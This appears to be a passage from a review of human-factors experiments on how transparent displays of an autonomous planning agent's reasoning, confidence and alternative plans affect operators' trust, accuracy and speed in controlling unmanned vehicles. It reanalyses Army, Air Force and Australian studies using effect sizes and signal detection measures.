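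However, the more useful fact in the critical comment might explain all of this, regardless of the comment's tone. To separate the effects of fact and tone, researchers could give both groups the same fact in different words. One agent might say that Plan A covers too little of the road, and the other that Plan B would cover all of it. A third group with a neutral agent, which listed the requirements the plan met and failed, would show whether criticism raises trust or compliments lower it, which the existing comparison can't show.

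Scores on one trust scale rose with transparency, but scores on another did not. Barnes and colleagues report a similar pattern across the earlier SAT experiments, where trust was either unaffected or higher when agents showed more information. They take this as a sign that people will trust an imperfect agent if it reveals its limitations. The third experiment is compatible with that view, but because the two scales gave different results, a designer needs to know what each one measures before relying on either.

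### Why the ratings rose so much more than performance

Participants rated the agent's usefulness and their own reliance much higher with the fuller display. The partial eta squared for these effects was about .65, compared with .17 for the number of correct choices in the second experiment. For a comparison of two displays in this design, it converts into the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change:

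d = √[ηp² / (1 − ηp²) × (N − 2) / N]

With 26 participants, the effect size d is about 1.3. If the changes in ratings were normally distributed, about nine in ten participants rated the fuller display higher. If performance had improved as consistently, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

Effect size depends on how consistent the change was across participants as well as how big it was, though, so a large one doesn't mean that participants found the display very useful. On a seven-point scale, an average rise of one point would produce a large effect size if the changes had a standard deviation of about three quarters of a point. Performance scores are much noisier, because one lucky guess or forgotten message can alter a participant's total. A modest real benefit could therefore produce a very large effect on the ratings and a non-significant one on performance.

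It is also possible that the extra information did not improve performance at all. Every participant used both displays and could easily see that one contained more. Someone who has just read several extra lines about arrival times and uncertainty will probably call them useful, partly because the experimenter evidently chose to add them. The rating would then show that participants noticed the information and approved of it, but not that it helped them choose better.

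Participants rated their reliance higher with the fuller display, but they agreed with the complimentary agent about as often as they did with the less detailed display, and with the critical agent less often. Perhaps they meant that they relied on the information and used it to overrule the agent's comments, which would be sensible. A researcher who had only the questionnaire might wrongly conclude that transparency made people follow the agent more.

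Self-reports can mislead in the other direction too. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, who study how people experience technology, point out that users who don't understand what a system is doing may not feel that it lacks transparency, and so may never ask for information that would help them. Ratings can also conflict. A cluttered screen can be useful even if it is less usable, but a designer who followed the ratings would have removed the uncertainty information after the second experiment and restored it after the third.

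A dummy display would help show what the usefulness ratings measure. It could add as many lines and symbols as the uncertainty display, but show only true information that is irrelevant to the choice, such as the vehicles' serial numbers and last service dates. If participants rated it nearly as useful as the uncertainty display, the ratings would mostly reflect how much information is on the screen.

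## Air Force experiments on how many agent plans to show, 2018 to 2019

Unlike the Army researchers, who gave participants two plans and varied how much the agent explained about them, Air Force researchers varied the number of plans and explained little. They plotted the agent's candidate plans on one graph so that operators could compare their benefits and drawbacks and judge the agent's recommendation for themselves.

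Deciding how many plans to show is difficult. If the screen shows only the agent's top-ranked plan, the operator can't see what she gives up by accepting it. But each extra plan takes time to read, and a badly chosen set can hide part of the problem. One compromise is to show a few plans that all achieve the commander's goal but differ in other respects. For example, if a vehicle has to reach a site within 20 minutes, one plan might save fuel and another might keep the vehicle out of the enemy's sight.

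### A graph for comparing plans

The Air Force graph is a parallel coordinates plot, and a version of it appears in the full IMPACT station. Each factor has a vertical axis, and each plan has a coloured line that crosses every axis at the plan's value for that factor.

The table gives four invented plans for inspecting the unidentified vessel. Quality is a number of points for how well the plan does the job. The figure in brackets is the height at which the plan's line would cross the axis, if every axis ran from the worst value at the bottom (0) to the best at the top (100):

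height = 100 × (worst − value) / (worst − best)

| Plan | Quality | Time | Fuel | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55 points (90) | 40 minutes (17) | 20 gallons (12) | 45% (27) |
| Q | 40 points (60) | 25 minutes (67) | 12 gallons (59) | 20% (73) |
| R | 30 points (40) | 15 minutes (100) | 16 gallons (35) | 50% (18) |
| S | 20 points (20) | 30 minutes (50) | 6 gallons (94) | 5% (100) |

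Plan P's line starts near the top of the quality axis and then drops sharply, while Plan S's line rises steadily from left to right. An operator can see at a glance that P does the best job and that S is cheap and stealthy. Plan R's line peaks at the time axis, and the plan is poor on everything else. Plan Q's line stays fairly level, a little above the middle.

All four plans are Pareto-optimal, so picking the best one from the graph requires someone to decide how much each factor matters. Plan Q could easily be the best compromise, but a display that showed only the top plan on each factor would omit it because Q doesn't rank first on any of them.

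### One plan, four plans or eight

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of the graph in a game where participants scored points by repeatedly choosing one of eight plans. The versions showed only the plan worth the most points, the four plans worth the most points, the top plan on each factor, or all eight plans. The single-plan version was significantly less effective than the others, both in participants' performance and in their opinions, but none of the other three was clearly best.

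The game may have hidden some differences because participants had unlimited time to look up the plans missing from the graph, and because the researchers had balanced the eight plans so that none was obviously right.

In a follow-up published in 2019, the group added a 30-second limit and two simulated agents that ranked the plans. One agent weighed all four factors, while the other ignored the risk of detection, and the researchers told participants about this omission. Twelve employees of an Air Force base, aged 19 to 51, each completed two trials with every combination of agent and number of plans on the graph (one, four or eight).

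A trial lasted 480 simulated minutes, long enough for about 15 choices. Each choice used the plan's time and fuel, and the computer then drew a random number to determine whether the enemy detected the vehicle. A detected vehicle earned no points. Participants lost 25 simulated minutes if they let the timer run out or had to refuel. A line of text always named the agent's top plan, and participants could hover the mouse over an axis or a vehicle's button to see the figures for any of the eight plans.

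Ignoring detection can change an agent's recommendation. Suppose an agent ignores detection and looks for the most points per minute. It will recommend Plan R, which offers 2 points a minute, over Plan Q, which offers 1.6. But R's vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of earning nothing, so R averages only 1 point a minute, while Q, with a 20 per cent risk, averages 1.28.

The table summarises the main results, with partial eta squared in the last column. For score and detections, this value measures how much the effect of the display depended on the agent.

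| Measure | Result | ηp² |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Lower with one plan than with four, but only with the agent that ignored detection | .40 |
| Response time | Fastest with four plans, slower with eight, slowest with one | .86 |
| Rated workload | Higher with one plan than with four or eight | .38 |
| Detections | More with eight plans than with one or four, but only with the agent that considered detection | .39 |

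The response times seem to conflict with the Army's second experiment, where people took longer when the screen showed more. The Air Force participants were slowest when the graph showed only one plan, because they didn't accept that plan on trust. They hovered over the axes and buttons to find the figures for the other seven, which took longer than reading them off the graph. The single-plan display made the same information harder to reach, which is probably also why workload rose.

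An operator with several other tasks waiting might not look at alternative plans. The researchers acknowledged that showing a single plan could be better for someone that busy. Their experiment can't rule this out because participants had nothing else to do during the 30 seconds.

Response times with four plans and eight differed by only about three seconds, which the researchers doubted would matter in practice. Scores did not differ significantly. Seven participants preferred four plans because they found the graph less cluttered, and four preferred eight because they could judge a plan by its position among all the others. The twelfth participant wanted four plans from the thorough agent and eight from the one that ignored detection.

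When they had the choice, participants as a group behaved much like the twelfth participant. In two extra trials without a time limit, they could switch freely between the displays. They chose four plans more often with the thorough agent and eight more often with the other (p = .03), and chose the single plan only once in total. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect agent, and arguably better evidence of calibrated trust than a questionnaire. But it depended on the researchers' warning about what information the agent lacked, and the students in the Army task got no such warning.

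The detection result is harder to explain. The researchers had expected more detections with the agent that ignored the risk, and they suggest that the warning made participants more careful with that agent. They also suspect that clutter caused the extra detections with eight plans. Luck could have contributed too. A participant made about 29 choices with each combination of agent and display. If each choice carried a 30 per cent risk of detection, chance would typically move her total by two or three. The average risk of the plans she chose would measure her caution better, because it doesn't depend on chance.

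The sample of twelve people was also small. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, an experiment of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The response-time differences were far bigger than that and are safe to believe. The difference in scores between one plan and four only just reached significance after correction (p = .05), and the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between four plans and eight in either direction.

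### Choosing the same plan as the agent

Participants chose the agent's top plan only about 35 per cent of the time. The researchers call this figure "agent reliance", but they warn that a participant's choice may match the agent's by coincidence.

Participants could have matched the agent in 35 per cent of tasks without being influenced by it, even though picking at random from eight plans would produce a match only 12.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a participant ignores the agent, but both tend to favour the same three good plans, each choosing the first in 50 per cent of tasks, the second in 30 per cent and the third in 20 per cent. They would still agree in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of tasks. Hiding the recommendation in some tasks would have shown how much agreement to expect without it.

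When the graph showed one plan, participants agreed with the thorough agent more often than they agreed with the other agent under any display. The researchers think people may have taken the recommended plan when the timer was running out. If so, the extra agreement reflects time pressure more than confidence in the agent. Overall, participants chose before the timer expired about 85 per cent of the time.

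The Air Force figure of 35 per cent can't be compared directly with the Army's first experiment, where students accepted about 64 per cent of recommendations. The students had only two plans to choose from, so choosing at random would have given 50 per cent. Because the Air Force task, unlike the students' task, had no right answer, its figure can't be used to tell whether participants were wrongly rejecting good advice (disuse) or sensibly overruling a mediocre planner.

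Their comments do suggest distrust. One participant said they trusted neither agent enough to rely on it. Trust ratings for the two agents did not differ significantly, although one agent left out a factor that could cost a participant all the points for a task. Many participants seem to have decided first and then tried to work out why the agent disagreed. Several concluded that it gave too much weight to fuel.

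### Naming the factors and showing their weights

The participants already knew which factors each agent considered. They wanted to know how much weight it gave each factor and whether it applied any cut-offs, such as a maximum acceptable risk. These two kinds of information are easy to confuse, but the four plans for the vessel show how much they can differ.

Suppose an agent scores each plan by multiplying its heights on the four axes by a set of weights, w, that add up to 1:

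score = w(quality) × height(quality) + w(time) × height(time) + w(fuel) × height(fuel) + w(detection) × height(detection)

This is a simple invented formula, not the one in the experiment. The next table applies it with four sets of weights.

| Weights | P | Q | R | S | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 70%, others 10% each | **69** | 62 | 43 | 38 | P |
| Quality 40%, others 20% each | 47 | **64** | 47 | 57 | Q |
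| Time 70%, others 10% each | 25 | 66 | **79** | 56 | R |
| Fuel 40%, others 20% each | 31 | 63 | 46 | **72** | S |

Each set of weights leads to a different recommendation. "The agent considered quality, time, fuel and detection" would be true of all four sets, so the operator could not work out from it which plan to expect or why. If she could see that fuel counted for 40 per cent on a night when the base had plenty of it, she would know why the agent recommended S and have a good reason to overrule it.

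In the Army's SAT model, both kinds of information belong to Level 2. The Army's displays did give a fairly rough idea of the weights. Cha and colleagues explain that the wedges of the pie chart in the first experiment showed the relative importance of factors such as speed and sensor coverage. In the second, the order and width of the scales showed how heavily the agent weighed each factor. A student could see that time mattered more to the recommendation than fuel, but not whether it mattered slightly more or five times as much.

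The move from wedges to scales probably made the priorities easier to read. In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015) had twelve people look up the state and priority of several factors on a pie chart and a bar chart. The participants were faster with the bar chart and preferred it. But the test concerned plans already under way, and it measured how quickly people found information rather than how well they chose.

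None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing weights. The Army's first experiment added the pie chart at the same time as the text and the new icons. In the second, all three displays showed the agent's priorities, so the priorities can't explain why people did better with one display than another. The Air Force participants asked for weights but never tried a display that had them. Their request is a good reason to test the effect of weights, but it is weaker evidence that weights would help, because people often approve of extra information that doesn't improve their decisions.

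Like the projections in the Army's second experiment, weights would probably help more when the commander's priorities had changed than when the agent was relying on an outdated fact.

Other displays leave out the weights too. Cha and colleagues describe phone navigation apps that report a slowdown and suggest a faster route, but don't show the trade-off behind the suggestion. They make a similar criticism of the Army's display for the small supply robot, which showed the robot's main motivation but not how it had ranked its goals. They suggest making the details available on request, so that people who don't need them have less to read.

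An alternative is to let the operator set the weights. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that designers of planning algorithms typically fix the weights in advance, and they investigate letting the operator guide the formula instead. Cha and colleagues describe a robot route planner by Shaikh and Goodrich in which the user balances "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". In one version, the user moves three sliders that always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. In another, which people found the most appealing and easiest to use, the user mixes the three as colours on a palette.

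An operator who sets the weights doesn't have to guess them, and can correct the agent when it puts too much emphasis on fuel. But she also has one more thing to adjust when she is busy, and she is responsible if she forgets to change the weights after a new order. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* recommends more research on this kind of two-way exchange, in which the operator both directs the agent and reads its output.

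### Later studies of teams

The Air Force group then studied operators who share a mission. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) describe a study on the station in which twelve people worked with a human teammate and twelve with an autonomous one. Team performance did not differ between the groups, but participants rated the human teammate higher for trust and reliability. They liked the station's task manager but wanted to see details such as a task's completion status without opening it, and to tell more quickly whose task it was. The researchers redesigned the task manager in response.

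In *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) tested displays for borrowing a teammate's vehicles during a simulated base defence. The eleven participants had experience of flying drones, operating drone sensors or managing battles. They completed just over half of their tasks and seldom asked to borrow a vehicle. Those who did said that the displays helped them keep track of the team, but that the request process needed to be quicker.

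## Australian experiments that repeated the plan choice, 2020 to 2026

Australian researchers have repeated the choice between Plan A and Plan B with more participants and many more missions per person. Like the Army's students, these participants usually chose better with a more transparent display. But almost all of the improvement came from accepting more of the agent's good recommendations, and participants rarely rejected more of the bad ones.

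Researchers at the University of Western Australia and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group ran these experiments. In her 2017 review for the defence group, Bhaskara wrote that findings so far had "not been clear-cut" about how much information, and what type, an agent should show. She then rebuilt the task with Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore, Isabella Gegoff and others. Several of their papers report d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias), which the Army papers did not.

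### An agent that gets its sums wrong

Participants in the Australian task can see everything they need on the screen, whereas Army participants had to remember messages that the agent had not received. The arithmetic is the difficult part. Each of two vehicles has three numbers: the minutes it needs to reach the search area, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. The mission's weights for these numbers may be lopsided (80, 10 and 10 per cent) or more balanced (40, 30 and 30). Yellow symbols on the map mark four conditions, such as rain or traffic. A condition raises or lowers one of a vehicle's numbers, but only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

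The agent, which the researchers call the Recommender, does the same calculation and offers the best-scoring plan as Plan A. The low-transparency display shows only how much weight the agent gives each number. The high-transparency display adds a table showing which vehicle the agent rates better on each number, and bar charts showing its calculations, including every condition it took into account. The researchers roughly match the low-transparency display to Level 1 of the SAT model and the high-transparency display to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

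In this example with invented numbers, time has a weight of 80 per cent. A drone would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 24, but a storm on the drone's path raises its time to 28 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The table shows four ways the agent might handle the storm.

| What the agent does | Storm delay on the chart | Drone's time on the chart | Plan A | Is Plan A right? |
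|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | 8 minutes | 28 minutes | Ground vehicle | Yes |
| Misses the storm | None | 20 minutes | Drone | No |
| Underestimates the storm | 2 minutes | 22 minutes | Drone | No |
| Overestimates the storm | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | Ground vehicle | Yes |

If the agent misses the storm, the drone's bar has no storm symbol, which a participant can notice by comparing the chart with the map. If the agent underestimates the storm, the participant has to notice that the chart shows 2 minutes while the map shows 8. The researchers included some harmless errors, like the overestimate in the table, so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed a mistake.

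Unlike the Army's agent, whose reasons were true but incomplete, the Australian agent can display false reasoning. For example, if it misses the storm, the high-transparency display draws a green border around the drone's bar to mark the drone as the faster vehicle. The task therefore tests whether a detailed explanation helps people when the explanation itself contains the error.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

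*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports the clearest gain in accuracy. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with each display, and the agent was right 75 per cent of the time. Each student saw 25 wrong recommendations per display, compared with three in the Army experiments, which makes the individual d′ values much more dependable.

The students' average d′ rose from 1.81 with the low-transparency display to 2.15 with the high-transparency one, F(1,129) = 24.53, ηp² = .16. Their acceptance of good recommendations rose from about 86 to 91 per cent, while their rejection of bad ones hardly changed, at 72 per cent with low transparency and 73 per cent with high. These rates amount to about four more correct choices per hundred missions with the high-transparency display.

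The same students had chosen correctly in about 83 per cent of their practice missions, which they did without the agent's help. With the low-transparency display, they were right about as often (82 or 83 per cent) but decided two or three seconds faster. The agent was less accurate than the students, and it improved their choices only when they could see its working. The comparison with practice is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and the students did them first, when they had the least experience.

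*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) includes two more comparisons. In both, the agent was right 80 per cent of the time and there were 50 missions per display. The table shows them alongside the 2024 results.

| Experiment | Participants | Good advice accepted, low to high transparency | Bad advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 86% to 91% | No significant change | 1.81 to 2.15 |
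| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first experiment | 73 | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, second experiment | 88 | Higher (d = 0.46) | No significant change | Not significant across all displays (p = .07) |

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers mixed the two displays at random within a block and let participants study the weights and conditions for six seconds before the agent's advice appeared. They suspect that the preview provided some of the same help as the high-transparency display, and that switching between displays kept participants from developing a routine for reading the charts. In the second experiment, they removed the preview and gave each display its own block, and the results were closer to those of 2024. In the last of three blocks, participants using the high-transparency display had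 a significantly higher d′ than those using the other display (d = 0.60), but there was no difference in the first block, so people may need practice before the charts help them.

In one part of each experiment, participants could also call up the fuller display themselves, but they did so on only 41 per cent of missions and were no more accurate as a result.

The team then pooled six of its experiments, including these two, and gave more weight to those with more precise results. High transparency improved d′ and the acceptance of good advice, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and raised trust and usability ratings. It did not improve the rejection of bad advice.

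The pooled result covers only one research group's work, and apparently not all of it. The four earlier experiments in the pool all found higher sensitivity with high transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in an experiment led by Bhaskara and published in 2021, more transparency led to poorer sensitivity and fewer correct rejections. That experiment therefore cannot be one of the four, and including it would have made the average benefit smaller.

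Accounts of that 2021 experiment conflict. Van de Merwe and colleagues count it among the studies in which transparency made decisions more accurate, and they state that no experiment in their review found a deterioration. Both accounts could be true if one addition to the display helped and a later one did harm. But someone who read only the review would not learn that a version of this task had produced a negative result.

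The Army's first experiment found a large rise in correct rejections, from 55 to 81 per cent, but the Australian ones found none. The Australian students started from a higher level, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the bad recommendations, so they had plenty of room to improve. A more likely reason is that the agents made different kinds of error. A true explanation that omits the commander's new order can remind an operator of that order, but a chart with a wrong number looks much like a correct one, and the operator has to redo the calculation to find the error. If this is correct, transparency protects people better against an agent that lacks information than against one that reasons badly. No experiment has tested this by including both kinds of error.

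### Is it bad to agree more often?

The Australian papers repeatedly warn that transparency biases people towards agreeing with the agent. A more negative c means a greater readiness to accept, and in the 2024 experiment the average c moved from −0.25 with the low-transparency display to −0.39 with the high-transparency display. The paper advises designers to be cautious because people may come to rely too much on incorrect advice.

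But some readiness to accept is sensible when the agent is usually right. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c* = ln[k(1 − p) / p] / d′.

Here p is the proportion of recommendations that are right, and k is how many times worse it is to accept a bad plan than to reject a good one. If the two mistakes are equally bad (k = 1) and p is 0.75, the best threshold is about −0.61 for the low-transparency display and −0.51 for the high-transparency one. Participants were too cautious with both displays, but they were closer to the best threshold with the high-transparency one.

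The answer changes if accepting a bad plan is much worse, as it might be at a real base. When k is 3, the best threshold for this agent is 0, and the participants' shift towards agreement would be in the wrong direction. High transparency would still have helped them, because they accepted more good plans without accepting more bad ones. If they had only become more willing to accept plans, without getting better at telling good plans from bad ones, their rate of correct rejection should have fallen from 72 per cent to about 63.

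The change in c is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Designers have reason to worry when operators accept more bad plans, as reportedly happened in Bhaskara's 2021 experiment.

### Stating the agent's confidence

The 2024 experiment also tested whether people choose better when shown the agent's confidence level. On every mission, 67 of the 131 participants saw a label describing the agent as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confident, respectively. The labels were accurate, as 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right in each block of 100 missions.

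Most of the uncertainty information in the Army experiments, such as the line about fog, pointed to something the operator could check. A confidence label covers the whole recommendation and doesn't show where the problem might be. The researchers hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the charts at the right moments. If so, the label and the high-transparency display would work best together.

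The group with labels did no better than the group without them. The two groups had almost the same average d′ (1.98 and 1.99), and their response times, workload, trust and usability ratings did not differ significantly either. The labels also did not make transparency more useful.

Participants took the labels into account, and the table shows how their choices differed between the two. The last column applies the formula for the best threshold, assuming that d′ is 1.85 and that both mistakes are equally bad.

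| Label | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Average c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | −0.53 | −1.19 |

When the agent was less confident, participants accepted fewer of its plans, took about 1.7 seconds longer over correct decisions and reported more workload. Their threshold for accepting a plan was almost exactly right. When the agent was highly confident, they shifted the threshold in the right direction but not nearly far enough. This second estimate is rougher because each display came with only five wrong high-confidence recommendations. High transparency did not change the pattern, so there is no sign that a low-confidence label led people to make better use of the charts.

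Even perfect use of the labels would have brought little benefit. With a d′ of 1.85, a participant who always used the best threshold would be right about 86 per cent of the time without labels and 88 per cent with them, and d′ calculated over all missions together would rise by about 0.2. With two groups of this size, a difference must be at least about 0.4 to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. The experiment shows that the labels made no large difference, but it could easily have missed a benefit this small.

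Confidence information can help more when it separates good advice from bad more sharply. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow bad advice when they could see the system's current confidence. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well just by rejecting it, and some reported doing so. By contrast, the Australian agent's low-confidence advice was right more than half the time.

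The agent's confidence labels also accurately reflected its reliability in the experiment. A real agent that had missed the storm might well report high confidence, because its calculations would show no problem. The students caught fewer errors in recommendations labelled highly confident, so a wrong label could lead operators to miss more errors.

### Higher stakes, less time and a second task

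The Australian group also tested several conditions that were not in the Army task. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) made some decisions carry a higher financial risk than others. Participants could check the agent's advice with a calculator, but they incurred a penalty each time they did.

When more money was at risk, participants checked more often, reported more workload and rejected more of the bad advice. Transparency, which varied between groups, did not make their decisions more accurate. The group with more transparency used the calculator less, and high stakes did not slow it down as they did with less transparency. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the display gave people what they needed, so that they avoided the penalty for checking without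 losing accuracy. But they may also have checked less because the detailed display reassured them, which would be dangerous with an agent whose displayed reasons are sometimes false. The experiment would have settled the question in favour of transparency if people had needed the calculator less and still caught more errors.

The effect of stakes may not be robust either. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants also lost more of their bonus for mistakes on high-risk missions, but risk affected neither their accuracy nor their speed.

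In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The 12-second limit was tight, since students in the 2024 experiment, who had up to 25 seconds, took 10 to 12 seconds on average to make a correct decision. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harmful effects of time pressure.

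Transparency can still help under time pressure. Suppose the short time limit lowers accuracy by six percentage points whichever display people use, and the high-transparency display raises it by four. A hurried operator would still be more accurate with that display than without it, but less accurate than an unhurried operator using the same display. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. Their experiment does not show whether a hurried operator would do even better with a shorter display, such as one with only Levels 1 and 3, as the SAT model suggests.

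In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants a second task, without automated help, to do alongside the missions. Participants again discriminated better between good and bad advice with higher transparency, mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports that transparency did not offset the negative effect of the second task. Workload, decision time, trust and usability also did not change in that experiment, which suggests that some of the side benefits in the pooled analysis depend on people being free to concentrate.

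### Agents that are more and less reliable

The Army's agent was wrong too often to show how people would respond to a more reliable one. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, divided 193 people into four groups. Each group used an agent that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable, with either a medium- or a high-transparency display. The medium-transparency display showed the agent's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed how the agent had reached each score.

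Besides choosing a plan, participants had to state whether the agent's information was accurate. The researchers counted a good recommendation as correctly used only if the participant both accepted the plan and judged the information correctly. By this strict measure, participants with the medium-transparency display did much worse with the less reliable agent than with the more reliable one (d = 1.06), while those with the high-transparency display did about equally well with both.

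Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that an unreliable agent usually causes. Their measure makes this less certain, because it scores sending the right vehicle but misjudging the information the same as rejecting a good plan, and only the latter is disuse. The team repeated the analysis on 90 missions that were identical for everyone and got the same result, which rules out differences in the missions as the explanation. High transparency therefore helped people recognise and use good advice from a mediocre agent, but part of the benefit may have been in judging the agent's calculations rather than in choosing vehicles.

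With the high-transparency display, participants rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable agent's bad plans but only 65 per cent of the more reliable agent's. With the medium-transparency display, reliability made no significant difference, and participants rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable agent's bad plans. High transparency therefore did not help participants catch the more reliable agent's rare errors. These results do not show that transparency caused the drop, because the interaction between display and reliability was not significant (p = .12) and participants saw at most 12 bad plans from the more reliable agent in 120 missions.

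Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking an agent they had found dependable, which they note can be a rational use of effort. Without eye-tracking, the researchers could not tell whether participants ignored the charts or read them and missed the mistakes, either of which would be a problem at a real base.

The experiment also compared trust in agents that deserved different amounts of it, which the Army's trust ratings could not do. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the less reliable agent at 2.30 on average and in the more reliable one at 3.14. Their trust clearly followed the agent's record, about equally well with both displays, and transparency had no effect on the ratings. People seem to have learned how far to trust the agent mainly from results, which the researchers showed them after every mission. An operator who rarely finds out whether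 a plan was the best one might depend more on the display.

### Information with and without a recommendation

In all of these experiments, participants received the extra information together with a recommendation. People who already have a recommendation may have less reason to study the information behind it, so some researchers argue that software should present its analysis and leave the conclusion to the operator. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by varying the recommendation and the information separately.

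Each of 142 students was assigned to a group that saw no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, on displays much like those of the reliability experiment. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had up to a minute for each mission. The recommendation was right 82.5 per cent of the time. In the missions without one, the charts contained the same kinds of mistakes, so students still had to decide whether to believe the charts.

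The researchers predicted that information would help more without a recommendation, because people would take greater care over it. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison | Correct choices | Time for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 85% | 17.4 seconds |
| Recommendation | 89% | 16.1 seconds |
| No recommendation, with extra information | 86% | 18.9 seconds |
| Recommendation, with extra information | 91% | 17.0 seconds |

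Recommendations made people faster and more accurate (F(1,139) = 27.0 for accuracy). When the researchers analysed the conditions with and without recommendations separately, extra information significantly improved choices with a recommendation (d = 0.50) but not without one. The paper's abstract reports that information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

The evidence that information helped only when there was a recommendation is weak, because its benefit did not differ significantly with and without one (interaction F = 1.30, p = .28). The effect size implies a benefit of four or five percentage points with a recommendation. The benefit without one could still have been a point or two, which the experiment would not have detected. The planned comparisons support the more limited conclusion that information helped when there was a recommendation to evaluate, and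 that the predicted advantage of leaving out the recommendation did not appear.

People examined the information a little more closely without a recommendation. After each choice, participants with extra information judged whether it was accurate, and they were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one, a difference that was just significant (p = .04). That one-point drop is small compared with the four points of accuracy that recommendations added to the choice itself, so these results give little support to the fear that recommendations make people stop thinking.

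That extra question complicates the comparison with the group that had no extra information, which had nothing to judge and so was never asked it. Participants who were asked about the agent's calculations on every mission had a reason to check them, and they also received feedback on their answers. Some of the benefit credited to the charts could have come from this practice at checking. Measuring how much would require a group that saw the charts but did not have to judge them.

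The question probably also explains why participants responded most slowly with a medium amount of extra information. They took 19.9 seconds, compared with 14.2 with no extra information and 15.7 with a large amount. Someone using the medium display sees a final score of 22 minutes for the drone and has to add up the conditions to check it. With the high-transparency display, she can compare each condition on the chart with the same condition on the map. Workload ratings were also higher with the medium display (59.3 out of 100) than with the high-transparency one (52.9). Gegoff and colleagues also credit the simple graphics, since some earlier experiments used text.

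This is good evidence for Chen and colleagues' 2014 suggestion that a display can save effort by doing some of the operator's calculations. It may also explain why operators using the fullest display decided more slowly in the Army's second experiment but usually decided faster in the Australian ones. The Australian charts reduced the amount operators had to work out, while the Army's yellow text gave them more information to consider.

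The experiment also left most of the agent's analysis on display when it removed the recommendation. When time counts for 80 per cent, a participant who sees the drone's bar at 22 minutes and the ground vehicle's at 24 has little need for the agent to name the drone. A display with only raw facts would test more directly whether people think better alone.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes an experiment with no, medium or high transparency. Only participants with better attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions, became more accurate as transparency increased. If this holds up, an average gain of a few points may reflect a useful gain for some operators and none for others, and a commander could not assume that a display that helped most operators would help a particular one. The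 finding may not be independent of the recommendation experiment. Gegoff and colleagues measured attention control but left the results out of their paper, so the two papers may describe some of the same students.

### The results among other transparency research

Two earlier reviews each covered five experiments. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and the other judged the testing of the theoretical models incomplete or inconclusive. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, screening 1,575 papers from 2000 to early 2021 and keeping 17 that compared levels of transparency in safety-critical work. In six of these, people responded to an agent's proposals, as in the plan-choice task. In five, they supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary, and in the other six they only watched.

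The case for transparency was strongest in experiments where people had to decide or act. Three of the experiments with proposals found that transparency improved people's acceptance of good advice and rejection of bad advice. One of these was Bhaskara's disputed 2021 experiment, and the other two were the Army's. The review's evidence on this point therefore comes entirely from variants of one task and doesn't separately confirm the results in this field. Among the experiments with proposals, one found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. The effects were unclear in experiments where people only watched.

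Some studies found that transparency had drawbacks other than added time. Airline pilots evaluating suggested diversions to other airports checked them less when the planner was more transparent, much like the participants who put away the calculator in Loft's experiment. In a nuclear power simulator, licensed operators responded faster and reported less workload when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled. But when an agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens, operators noticed fewer deviations in the process and verified less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the new screens distracted them. The same could happen at an IMPACT station if the agent's reasons appeared far from the map.

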